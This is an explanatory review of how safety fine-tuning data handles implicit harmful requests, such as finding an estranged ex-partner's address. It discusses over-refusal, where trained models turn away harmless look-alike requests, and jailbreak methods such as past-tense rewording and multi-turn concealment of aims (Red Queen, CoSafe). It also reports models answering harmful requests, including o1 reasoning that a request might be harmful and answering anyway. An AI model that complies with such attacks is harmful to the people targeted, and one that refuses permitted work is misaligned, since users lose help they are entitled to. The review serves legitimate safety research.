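# Training language models to refuse implicit harmful requests: the gap in safety data, how to fill it, and the cost in over-refusal

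## What safety fine-tuning data is, and what makes a harmful request implicit

Safety fine-tuning further trains a language model on examples of how to respond to harmful and borderline requests. Developers want the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with stalking, and to answer nearly everything else. They do this largely by collecting harmful requests, writing the answer they want for each, and training the model on the pairs. This works fairly well when the harm is explicit in the request, but less well when the harm is clear only from the context. One possible cause is the data, which may contain few requests of the second kind.

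### How a chat model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the resulting base model continues text but does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

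Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer requests, using pairs of a request and a target response. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, points out that only the response tokens count towards the loss, the error that training reduces. The model therefore practises writing responses to requests, but never practises judging requests as a separate task. Any skill it gains at recognising harm is a by-product of learning when to refuse.

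SFT shows the model good responses but doesn't show it which of two responses is better. Preference training does, using annotators' rankings of several responses to the same request. One method first trains a reward model, a second network that predicts the annotators' preferences as a score, and then adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead trains the chat model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

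Few companies publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 models show roughly how much of a model's training is devoted to safety. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The SFT of the smaller reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples, of which about 90,000, or 4%, came from safety datasets. Preference training used about 12,000 safety prompts out of 200,000. A last stage of reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, with no separate safety set. Much of what such a model learns about refusing therefore comes from a small part of its training data, and a gap in that part could matter a good deal.

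A safety example can be very short. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* described in May 2024 how the company wanted its models to behave, and OpenAI has since revised the spec. In one of its examples, a user asks for tips for getting away with shoplifting. The ideal response is "I can't help with that," while the non-ideal response starts to list methods. OpenAI offered the example to illustrate policy, but it has the same format as training data. The request and the ideal response form an SFT pair. Adding the non-ideal response makes a preference example, with the refusal preferred and the list rejected.

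The target answer to a harmful request can be a refusal, an explanation, or help limited to what is harmless, though plain refusals are common. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) built its safety set by pairing each harmful request with a refusal drawn at random from twenty fixed ones, such as "I can't assist with that", and adding two harmless requests for each harmful one. The refusals were varied so that the model would not learn to rely on one phrase. But none of the twenty indicates what was wrong with the request, so the model has to learn from the requests alone what separates those it should refuse from those it should answer.

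### Explicit and implicit harmful requests

An explicit harmful request states its harmful aim, as the shoplifting question does. An implicit one leaves the reader to infer its aim from context, from a reference to earlier text, or from what an answer would enable. *HarmTransform* (2025) makes much the same distinction, describing implicit queries as those that express malicious intent in an indirect or seemingly benign form. It also says that safety training has so far concentrated on explicit requests.

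A user tells a chat model that a former partner moved away some months ago and cut off contact. The user would like to talk to her again and asks how to find out where she lives now. The user hasn't mentioned stalking, but a careful reader would still hesitate, because someone who moves and cuts off contact has probably decided that she doesn't want to see the user, and her address would make a visit possible. The worry is reasonable. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a US government survey from 2016/2017 in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men reported that an intimate partner had stalked them at some point.

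In another version of the conversation, the user says that their sister has moved house and sent a letter inviting them to visit. The user then asks how to find out where she lives now, in exactly the same words as before, and the model should help.

Requests can be implicit in different ways, and the skill a model needs to catch them varies too. Sometimes the request refers back to something harmful named earlier. For example, a user pastes a news story about a man who secretly tracked his wife through her phone, then asks, "How would I set that up?" To recognize the harm, the model has to connect "that" to the tracking in the story. Such requests are not always harder for models than plain ones. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested five open models of the time on harm carried by references to earlier turns, and the share of harmful answers rose in three of them and fell in two.

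The conversation about the former partner also contains a word that refers back, "she", but it refers to a person, and the text never names a harmful act. A model can infer the user's purpose only from the circumstances, which requires some understanding of why people move away and stop replying.

A single sentence with no earlier text can also hide a harmful aim behind neutral wording. "How can I see my girlfriend's location without her phone notifying her?" reads like a technical support question, but the answer would enable covert tracking. A model can detect this harm only by considering the answer as well as the question's wording.

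Each request in the training data needs a label, refuse or answer. An annotator can label the shoplifting question from the sentence itself, but neither label is right for "how do I find out where she lives now?" Marking it harmful teaches the model to refuse the invited sibling, and marking it harmless teaches the model to help the former partner. Including the question twice, once with each label, does not help if the dataset keeps only the last sentence, because the model then has one input with two different targets. It minimises its loss by refusing with a probability equal to the share of refusals among the copies. If seven in ten copies were labelled "refuse", the model would refuse about seven times in ten, whoever was asking.

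The label therefore has to apply to the whole conversation. The labelling instructions in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) ask the labeller to work out first what the user is literally asking for, and then whether a hidden harmful intent lies behind it. The literal request is identical for the former partner and the sister, so the two labels differ only because of the second step. Even with the full text, the labels could be wrong, since the user in the first conversation might have court papers to serve, and a stalker could invent a sister. Annotators can only judge which intent is likely, and they will sometimes disagree.

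### Alarming words and harmful results

A request can sound harmful or harmless, and answering it can be harmful or harmless, which gives four kinds of request. The grid below follows one that *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan et al., 2025) used to build a test set. "Result" means what would follow if the model answered in full.

| | Harmful result | Harmless result |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming wording** | "Help me stalk my ex." | "My ex is stalking me. How do I get a restraining order?" |
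| **Neutral wording** | A former partner has moved away and cut contact. "How do I find out where she lives now?" | A sister has moved and sent an invitation. "How do I find out where she lives now?" |

The word "stalk" is a surface cue, meaning that it tends to appear in harmful requests but does not make a request harmful, as the question about the restraining order shows. Explicit harmful requests mostly fall in the top left cell and implicit ones in the bottom left. The match is not exact because a conversation can contain an alarming word and still leave the aim unstated, as with the news story about the tracked wife.

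Suppose a developer trains only on the top left and bottom right cells, with 500 requests from each. A model could fit this data by refusing when a full answer would do harm (the harm rule) or by refusing when the wording is alarming (the wording rule). Wording and result always agree in these two cells, so both rules give the correct decision on all 1,000 requests, and the training loss does not favour the harm rule. A test set drawn from the same cells would not reveal the difference either, because both rules would score 100%. If the developer adds 100 requests from each of the other two cells, the wording rule gets only 1,000 of the 1,200 requests right while the harm rule still gets them all, so training now penalises the wording rule.

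Some methods of producing safety data create requests whose harm is, by design, explicit in the wording. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a multilingual safety corpus of more than a million prompts by removing the phrases that made existing English requests harmful and filling the gaps with other terms, harmful or harmless. Including harmless terms improves the data because the same sentence frame appears with both labels, but the label still depends on the words in the gap. The method had no good way to handle requests whose harm depends on accompanying information, so they dropped the contextual category when they took requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing refusals.

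The arithmetic above shows that a shortcut is available, but not that trained models take it, and a model could well learn some mixture of the two rules. There is evidence, though, that a single word can affect whether a model refuses. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took 130 prompts that all eight of their models had answered and appended an alarming word unrelated to the request. Refusals rose in every model, by between 10 and 49 percentage points. The prompts came from a harmful set, so many of the new refusals were the right outcome, but for a poor reason, since the request itself had not changed.

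### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A model can make two kinds of error. Harmful compliance is answering a request that it should have refused or answered only in part, for example by helping the user track down the former partner. Over-refusal is refusing a request that it should have answered, for example by turning away the user with the sister's invitation. A model that judges requests only by their wording makes both errors, one in each of the cells where the wording and the result don't match.

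Reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones with similar scores. Reducing both errors together requires more accurate scores, so that the former partner and the sister no longer receive similar ones.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured these two kinds of change separately in 13 models. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation, mainly moved the cut-off. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The prompts had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well a model told safe requests from unsafe ones. The models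 differed greatly in that ability, so the trade-off between the errors is not the same for every model.

That experiment changed the instructions but not the training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary request–response pairs plus 1,000 harmful requests with safe refusals. Two models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests and the smallest refused 75%, but refusals of harmless look-alikes exceeded 20%. Both rates rose together as training went on. In one example, the harmful request is about "terminating people I don't like" and its harmless counterpart is about how to "eliminate jobs at my company".

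Lu and colleagues attribute the spillover to similarity between requests. Training a model to refuse a request *x* changes the probability that it refuses another request *x′* by an amount roughly proportional to *K*(*x′*, *x*), which measures how far training on the two requests moves the model's parameters in the same direction. *K* between harmful requests and their look-alikes was high at the start of ordinary SFT and stayed high throughout, so the training did little to separate the two groups. The study didn't test the former partner and the sister, but two conversations that end in the same sentence are likely to have a high *K* as well. If a developer adds only the former partner's conversation, with a refusal, the model will probably become more likely to refuse the sister too, unless the training set also contains her invitation with a helpful answer.

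## Checking whether a safety dataset contains safe responses to implicit requests

A developer who suspects that a safety dataset lacks implicit requests can audit it in five steps: taking a sample, removing near-duplicates, labeling where the harm in each request becomes visible, counting the safe responses, and testing how well a simple word-based classifier separates harmful requests from benign ones. The published audits discussed here each cover one or two of these steps. None includes the labeling step, which matters most for implicit requests.

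### Sampling and removing near-duplicates

The auditor should sample whole conversations, not only their final messages. Implicit requests may be rare, so the sample size matters. If a random sample of *n* harmful requests includes no implicit ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that implicit requests make up less than about 3/*n* of all harmful requests in the dataset. For a sample of 400, that limit is 0.75%, so a dataset with 100,000 harmful requests could still contain up to about 750 implicit ones.

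Near-duplicates make a dataset look more varied than it is. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity between every pair of requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests were near-identical to another request, and at 0.99, more than 11% were almost exact copies. No threshold is standard, so they ran the same check on an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, at 16%, compared with 3.5% in its mathematics sample.

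Golchin and Wetter also listed the most frequent words and short phrases in the two sets combined. The list includes "without getting caught", "step-by-step instructions" and several phrases that begin with "steal". These are all surface cues, even though "without getting caught" contains only ordinary words.

AdvBench and HarmBench are test sets, so their wording mainly affects how much one can trust the scores. But developers also reuse them as seeds for training data. Neuwinger and colleagues included HarmBench requests in their multilingual corpus, and *SafeInt* (2025), a defence that adjusts a model's internal activations, built part of its training data from 128 AdvBench instructions. Any duplicates and stock phrases among the seeds are likely to carry over into training.

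When removing duplicates, it is better to compare a small sample with the full dataset than to check only within the sample, because most copies of a sampled request lie outside it. If every request had exactly one duplicate and the auditor sampled a tenth of the dataset, only about one sampled request in ten would have its duplicate in the sample. Removing duplicates can also delete useful data. The conversations about the former partner and the sister end in the same sentence and might well count as duplicates, but a model needs both to learn the difference. Comparing requests only with others that have the same label avoids this problem.

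### Labelling where the harm becomes visible

One way to label the requests is to show the annotator each conversation in stages. The annotator sees the final sentence alone, then the rest of the message, then the earlier turns, and records the stage at which the request first looks harmful. The shoplifting question looks harmful at the first stage. "How do I find out where she lives now?" looks harmful only after the annotator reads that she moved away and cut off contact, which the user may have written in the same message or several turns earlier.

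Some requests look harmful from the final sentence even though it doesn't state a harmful aim. An example is the question about seeing a girlfriend's location without her phone notifying her. The annotator should mark these requests separately, because they still count as implicit.

The audit should also have a class for harmless requests. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined the prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers for HH, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. Counting these as harmful requests with neutral wording would make the dataset seem to contain more implicit requests than it does.

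If an auditor uses an existing safety classifier to label the responses, the choice of classifier can change the result a great deal. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine classifiers on 180 items from BeaverTails, a large public training set. Their accuracy against the dataset's own labels ranged from 18% to 80%. Errors in those labels may explain some of the disagreement, but an auditor with only one classifier couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

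### Counting the safe responses

A dataset can contain an implicit request and still teach the wrong lesson, if the response is harmful or makes no sense. The auditor therefore needs two counts for each class. Suppose that 800 harmful requests give these invented results:

| Where the harm becomes visible | Harmful requests | With a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Final sentence, aim stated | 720 | 650 |
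| Final sentence, aim inferred from what an answer would enable | 60 | 30 |
| Rest of the same message | 20 | 8 |
| Earlier turn | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 86% of the requests have a safe response, but only 38 of the 80 implicit requests do. The dataset has no examples of harm that depends on an earlier turn. The developer would need to write new responses for the second and third rows and new requests for the fourth.

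The share of safe responses can be low even where the harm is explicit. Crowdworkers built the harmlessness part of HH by picking the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the preferred response. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred responses and found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been preferred because the alternative was worse.

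Such responses can make poor training targets. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on general instructions, with and without HH and two other public safety sets. Adding the safety sets raised harmful compliance on HarmBench from 59.1% to 66.0%. Compliance fell from 66.0% to 27.3% on one collection of disguised requests, but the added data drew on the same collection. The researchers suspect that the preferred responses were better than their alternatives but not good in themselves. They didn't test this explanation separately.

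Counting responses that contain "I can't" or similar phrases would be quicker, but it would count some harmful responses as safe. The same researchers found responses in Tulu2Mix, a general instruction-tuning collection, that began by refusing and then complied. Harmful answers can also pass as safe when they are polite and confident. Suleymanov and colleagues found an answer labeled "safe" in a safety benchmark that presented false medical advice as fact, explaining how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. They list several such cases but give no error rate, so it is hard to know how common they are.

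### Testing with a word-based classifier

The last step measures how well words alone predict the labels. The auditor counts the words and word pairs in each request and scales up the counts of those that are rare in the dataset (TF-IDF). A logistic regression learns a weight for each word or pair and uses the weighted sum to estimate the probability that the request is harmful. The classifier has no information about consequences and almost none about how the parts of a conversation relate, so it is in effect the wording rule from the previous section, fitted to the dataset. A common score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

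Word-based classifiers often do well on safety data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that they detect toxicity and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, with AUROC scores between 0.90 and 0.98. *Baszta* (2026) uses a different metric, averaged over harm categories. On a Polish safety dataset, a word-based classifier scored 0.868 and a fine-tuned neural model scored 0.911. On a second dataset, their scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496, so much of what either classifier had learned did not carry over.

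A high score means that a model could fit most of the labels from wording alone, not that a trained model does so. The auditor should also compute the score using just the implicit and benign requests. If AUROC is 0.97 overall but 0.55 for implicit requests, wording predicts the labels well for most of the dataset but barely better than chance for the implicit requests.

A low overall score could mean that the developer included harmless requests with alarming wording and harmful ones with neutral wording, as intended, or that the labels are random, which would also give a score near 0.5. The auditor can tell the two apart by having several people label the same requests. If they mostly agree with each other and with the dataset, the labels contain real information that the wording does not.

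The classifier may also pick up differences that have nothing to do with harm. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpfulness part of HH contains many words about food, such as "oregano" and "squash", while the harmlessness part tends to contain slurs and words about crime. A classifier trained to separate the two parts could do well by recognising food words. Inspecting the words with the largest weights usually reveals this problem.

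Differences between sources are less obvious, but a classifier can also use them to separate harmful from benign requests. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign, and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations. AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset was represented in training, but 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Part of the higher score came from recognising a prompt's source, since some sources contained only one class. A classifier trained on words could do the same. An auditor can reduce the problem by taking harmful and benign requests from the same source, or by holding out whole sources as Fomin did.

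### What the main public training sets contain

BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildJailbreak are three of the main public safety datasets. Their papers don't classify requests by where the harm becomes visible, but their construction methods indicate roughly what an audit would find.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from prompts collected mainly from Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. They kept only the first question of each dialogue and added context to questions that seemed too short or incomplete. The prompts average 13.6 words. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, generated several answers to each prompt, and annotators judged each question and answer together across 14 categories of harm. The larger release has 16,851 distinct prompts and 333,963 question-answer pairs, of which 44.64% are labelled "safe".

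Each BeaverTails item has one question and one answer, so the dataset cannot contain harm that depends on an earlier turn. It may contain neutral questions with harmful answers, but many of its prompts probably state the harm openly because they came from people trying to provoke the model. The "safe" label also covers more than safe responses as defined here, because an answer that makes no sense can receive it. Chehbouni and colleagues ran a classifier on the harmless pairs and estimated that 19% were unhelpful in this way. That figure is rough, since the classifier was right about 79% of the time on unhelpful responses in HH.

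Researchers who use BeaverTails sometimes describe its labels incorrectly. Its smaller release has 30,207 pairs, of which about 12,900 (42.68%) are labeled safe. Yet *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) describes training on 27,186 safe pairs from this release and testing on 3,021 unsafe ones. Those numbers are almost exactly 90% and 10% of the release, which suggests an ordinary train-test split made without regard to the labels. If so, the training set probably included thousands of unsafe answers.

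The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) comes from the same research group and has more prompts. It contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question–answer pairs, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Language models wrote at least 77.6% of the prompts. The researchers gave the main model a safety guideline and example prompts for each category, asked for prompts of increasing severity, and had the model lengthen the results with extra context. This adds variety, but extra context does not make a request implicit. For example, "Help me stalk my ex, who moved away in March" is just as explicit as "Help me stalk my ex".

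HH and PKU-SafeRLHF are still in use. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trained models on HH and on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

WildJailbreak comes closest to filling the gap. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes about 262,000 pairs of a prompt and a response, in four groups:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 50,050 | 50,050 |
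| **Indirect** | 82,728 | 78,706 |

The plain benign prompts share keywords with harmful ones or discuss sensitive topics harmlessly. The indirect harmful prompts are disguised versions of the plain harmful ones, and each comes with the refusal written for its plain version. The indirect benign prompts have a similar style but no harmful aim. The plain harmful prompts are not all explicit. One published example asks the model to diagnose the user's symptoms and states no intention to do harm.

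The gap is therefore partial, and HarmTransform's point that safety training has concentrated on explicit requests is better read as a claim about emphasis. It is still unclear whether WildJailbreak's indirect prompts resemble the implicit requests that ordinary users write, which can be much shorter. The question about the girlfriend's phone is about a dozen words long. The 2,000 indirect harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's evaluation set average 142 tokens, compared with 18 for HarmBench's 400 direct requests, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026). WildJailbreak's training prompts are probably about as long as its evaluation prompts, since the same method produced them.

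Besides being longer, a disguised request usually contains added material, such as a story or an invented purpose, and a model could learn to look for that material. The indirect benign prompts should discourage this because they contain such material too. But they don't help the model with a short, undisguised question that leaves out the user's aim. To check for such questions, an auditor could read the shortest indirect prompts, which start at 18 tokens in the evaluation set, and count how many sound like something a user would type.

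### Why the gap arises

The seeds are one cause. People who build a test of refusals want requests that a model should clearly refuse, so that nobody disputes the scores. According to Saglam and Kalogerias, HarmBench excludes requests with plausible benign uses. This makes sense for a test, but it removes requests like the one about the former partner, which could come from someone who needs to serve court papers. A developer who uses the test to seed training data therefore starts without those requests. Prompts written to illustrate a category of harm may have a similar bias, because the easiest way to illustrate stalking is to mention it explicitly.

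Annotators who label single messages miss harm that depends on earlier ones. The BeaverTails annotators did better by judging each question and answer together, which let them notice a harmful answer to a neutral question. But the only question they saw from each dialogue was the opening one, so they could not label anything that happened later.

Implicit requests are often ambiguous, which leads annotators to disagree about them. BeaverTails reports that annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. With labels split roughly 45 to 55, chance alone would give about 51% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would then be about 0.63. Chehbouni and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.50 when they labelled 400 HH responses a second time. PKU-SafeRLHF also notes inconsistent labels between annotators. If a developer keeps only the items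 on which everyone agrees, the dataset becomes cleaner but loses a larger share of its implicit requests than of its explicit ones.

Finally, a pipeline may discard requests for which it never obtained a safe response. For example, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) gave a model prompts from a public safety dataset, ran its answers through the safety classifier Llama Guard, and kept 1,000 pairs that passed. If the classifier catches a harmful answer to an implicit request, this kind of filter discards the request too, even though the model most needs to learn from the requests it gets wrong. Suppose a pipeline starts with 800 explicit and 200 implicit requests, and the model answers 95% of the explicit ones safely but only 60% of the implicit ones. The filter keeps 760 explicit and 120 implicit requests, so the implicit share falls from 20% to about 14%.

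The filter also misses some harmful answers. Ji, Hong and colleagues tested the original Llama Guard and its successor on their question–answer pairs, and the two models flagged 59% and 87% of the unsafe pairs, respectively. Answers that help with neutrally worded requests may be especially easy to miss, though they did not report results for such requests. It is more reliable to set the failed requests aside and write safe responses for them.

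### Harm carried by reference across turns

Requests whose harm depends on an earlier turn are the type most clearly missing from these sets. CoSafe, published in 2024, was an early attempt to test models on them. Yu and colleagues observed that existing dialogue datasets usually put the harmful question at the start, where a model can detect it more easily. They used GPT-4 to expand 100 prompts from each of the 14 BeaverTails categories into three-turn dialogues, one per prompt, in which the last question referred back to something harmful without naming it.

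The five models tested had 6 to 8 billion parameters. A moderation model classified each answer as harmful or not, and GPT-4 separately scored how harmless it was.

| Model | Harmful answers, single prompt | Harmful answers, dialogue | Decrease in harmlessness (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| Llama 2 | 14.5% | 39.4% | 56% |
| Llama 3 | 34.9% | 11% | 30.5% |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
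| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% |

The last column gives CoSafe's best-known result, a range from 13.9% to 56%. These percentages measure how much harmlessness decreased between the single prompt and the dialogue, not the share of harmful answers. The two measures also conflict. For Llama 3, the moderation model found about two-thirds fewer harmful answers in the dialogues, while the GPT-4 scores indicated a large loss of harmlessness. Yu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 refused more often and that the longer dialogues gave models more information to notice the harm. That would explain the drop in harmful answers but not really the lower GPT-4 scores.

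The test has other weaknesses. In three of the 50 dialogues that Yu and colleagues read, the final question had drifted from the meaning of the original or become less harmful. The models tested are also small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. CoSafe is more useful as a template for the missing class, because each dialogue has a single-prompt version to compare it with.

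Yu and colleagues also tried two remedies that need no training. Telling Mistral to respond safely reduced its rate of harmful answers from 15.3% to 10.4%, and asking it to work out what the request referred to before answering reduced the rate to 12.9%. Its helpfulness score fell from 8.41 out of 10 to 7.69 with the first remedy and 7.55 with the second. In another 2024 study of implicit reference, Wu and colleagues (a different Wu) found that larger models failed more often. They did not try fine-tuning because they feared it would cause over-refusal.

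## Testing whether the missing examples are what causes the failures

An audit can show that a dataset has few implicit harmful requests, but not that this shortage is why the model answers such requests. The model could be failing for other reasons, some of which more examples would not fix.

### Four explanations

Suppose a model helps the user find the former partner who moved away. Its training data may have contained no requests of this kind, so it was never trained to refuse them. Training may have taught it to refuse requests that contain alarming words, and this conversation has none. The model may have failed to infer what the user probably wants, or the conversation may contain too little information for anyone to infer it.

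Each explanation suggests a different experiment:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Train with and without implicit requests, keeping everything else equal | Failures fall only in the model that had the examples | Yes |
| Surface cues | Change the wording but keep the aim, then change the aim but keep the wording | Refusals follow the wording | Yes, if it includes harmless requests with the same wording |
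| Aim not inferred | Ask the model separately what the user probably wants | The model names a harmless aim where people see a harmful one | Perhaps, if the data teaches the inference |
| Too little information | Ask several people to judge the conversation, then add the missing fact | People disagree until they have the fact, and the model's answer changes once it has the fact | No |

Missing examples and reliance on surface cues often occur together, but fixing them takes different training data. If missing examples are the only problem, adding harmful requests with safe responses might be enough. A model that relies on surface cues also needs training on harmless requests like the one about the sister's invitation.

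When a conversation contains too little information to show the user's aim, more labels can't supply it. The developer has to decide what a good answer looks like when the aim is unknown.

The experiment on surface cues is hard to set up because requests meant to differ only in outcome can also differ in telling ways in their wording. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses pairs of such requests. One pair contrasts embezzling from an employer "without getting caught" with handling the employer's funds honestly. "Without getting caught" is one of the stock phrases that Golchin and Wetter found in public test sets, so a model could separate the two requests by wording alone. The same paper also has a five-step ladder of requests, from planning a monthly budget to laundering money. The middle step, keeping cash deposits under the reporting threshold, is more useful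 here because it contains no obviously alarming word.

To find out whether a model inferred the aim, researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that such a probe detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous partway through the model but still got a harmful answer. So a model may infer the aim and answer anyway, a possibility the four explanations leave out. One possible reason, from *HARC* (2026), is that in Llama 3.1 8B the internal directions that represent harmfulness and refusal are separate and diverge most in the late layers.

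The probe, too, may be detecting alarming words rather than the aim of the request, since word-based classifiers score about as well on similar tasks. Its score would be better evidence that it detects the aim if the harmful and harmless prompts had the same wording.

### Adding the missing examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) ran the clearest early test of whether missing examples cause the failures. They had found that putting harmful requests in the past tense often made models answer requests they would otherwise refuse, so they tested whether training on reworded requests would fix this.

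They randomly chose 50 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, for training. They paired 394 reworded versions of those 50 with the same refusal, "Sorry, I can't help with that". They mixed these pairs with different amounts of ordinary conversation from OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each mixture. They tested each model on the other 50 requests, with 20 attempts per request. An attack succeeded if GPT-4 judged any of the 20 answers harmful. They measured over-refusal as the share of 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics that the model refused.

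| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Harmful success over 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 920 | 0% | 61% |

The improvement is large and does not depend on the judge. With Llama 3 70B judging instead of GPT-4, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 47% to 10% with the smallest share of refusals in the training mixture, and to 0% with the larger shares. The model also refused reworded versions of requests it had not trained on, so it had not just memorised the 50 it had seen. The differences among the last three mixtures mean little, since one request is 2% of the 50 tested. The 47% baseline probably comes from all 100 requests, because 47% of 50 is not a whole number, but this could hardly account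 for such a large drop.

It is less clear what the model learned. The training and test requests were reworded in the same kind of way, so the result shows that the learning transfers to new topics, but not that it transfers to new ways of leaving an aim unstated. It doesn't suggest that the fine-tuned model would handle the former partner's conversation any better.

The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model learned a new surface cue. The harmless test requests matched the harmful ones in topic, but the study reports no test on harmless questions with the changed grammar. A model that refused this grammar whenever the topic was sensitive would also have scored close to 0%. The ordinary conversations probably included some harmless questions with the same grammar, which would make the model less likely to refuse all of them. But few of those questions were likely to be about sensitive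 topics.

Another possibility is that the model simply became more cautious. At 2% refusals, harmful success fell by 50 points and over-refusal rose by only 3, but a modest rise in caution could still produce much of that drop because the two columns are on different scales. One harmful answer in 20 attempts is enough for a success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 74% over 20 attempts would correspond to about 6.5% per attempt, and 24% to about 1.4%. The fall per attempt would then be about 5 points, not far from the rise in over-refusal. These per-attempt figures are rough, because real requests differ in difficulty.

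Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared their model only with the original, which had no additional training. A control model would settle whether the reworded examples caused the improvement. They could have trained one on the same ordinary conversations and 394 refusals of harmful requests phrased in the usual grammar. If it had also improved to 24%, the rewording would not explain the improvement.

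A different problem with the over-refusal figures is that the share of refusals and the total amount of training changed together. Every mixture had 394 refusals, while the number of ordinary conversations fell from about 19,300 to 920. With the same number of passes through the data, the model with 2% refusals would have trained on 15 times as many examples as the one with 30%. A developer can't conclude that 5% refusals will cause 22% over-refusal, because a mixture of 1,000 refusals and 19,000 ordinary conversations has the same share but might behave quite differently. To choose the proportions, developers need experiments that vary one of these quantities at a time.

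Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the models originally failed mainly because the reworded requests were unlike the refusal examples in earlier training. The result fits this explanation, but fixing a failure by adding examples does not prove that their absence caused it. OpenAI's training data is also private, so nobody outside the company could check whether such examples were missing.

Some of their other results are harder to attribute to missing data alone. A different change of grammar succeeded only 25% of the time on the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggest that training data may contain more harmful requests in that form, or that models may interpret the form as more threatening, but they did not test which is right. They also looked at o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In the successful cases, summaries of its reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, and the model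 often answered anyway. More examples might still help such a model, but it would need to learn to refuse requests it has already identified as possibly harmful.

### Adding conversations that conceal the aim

Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, tried a similar remedy for multi-turn conversations in which the user conceals a harmful aim. They collected 11,200 conversations in which models had given harmful answers and had Llama 3.1 405B write a safe response to each. They then used DPO to train three Llama 3.1 models to prefer the safe responses, and tested them on 5,539 other conversations.

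| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.2% | 0.1% |

The first baseline is doubtful because the same paper gives 19.79% for the older Llama 3 8B and no separate result for Llama 3.1 8B. The other two drops are large enough to show that preference training on the missing type can nearly eliminate the failure on similar conversations.

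The training and test conversations were very similar, though. All of them came from combining 40 scenarios with harmful actions in 14 categories, and the training set included 20 conversations from every combination. A model could have done well by refusing whenever it recognised one of the 40 scenarios. Testing harmless conversations built on the same scenarios would have revealed this, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Scores for general reasoning and instruction-following changed little, but a model can keep those abilities and still refuse too many borderline requests.

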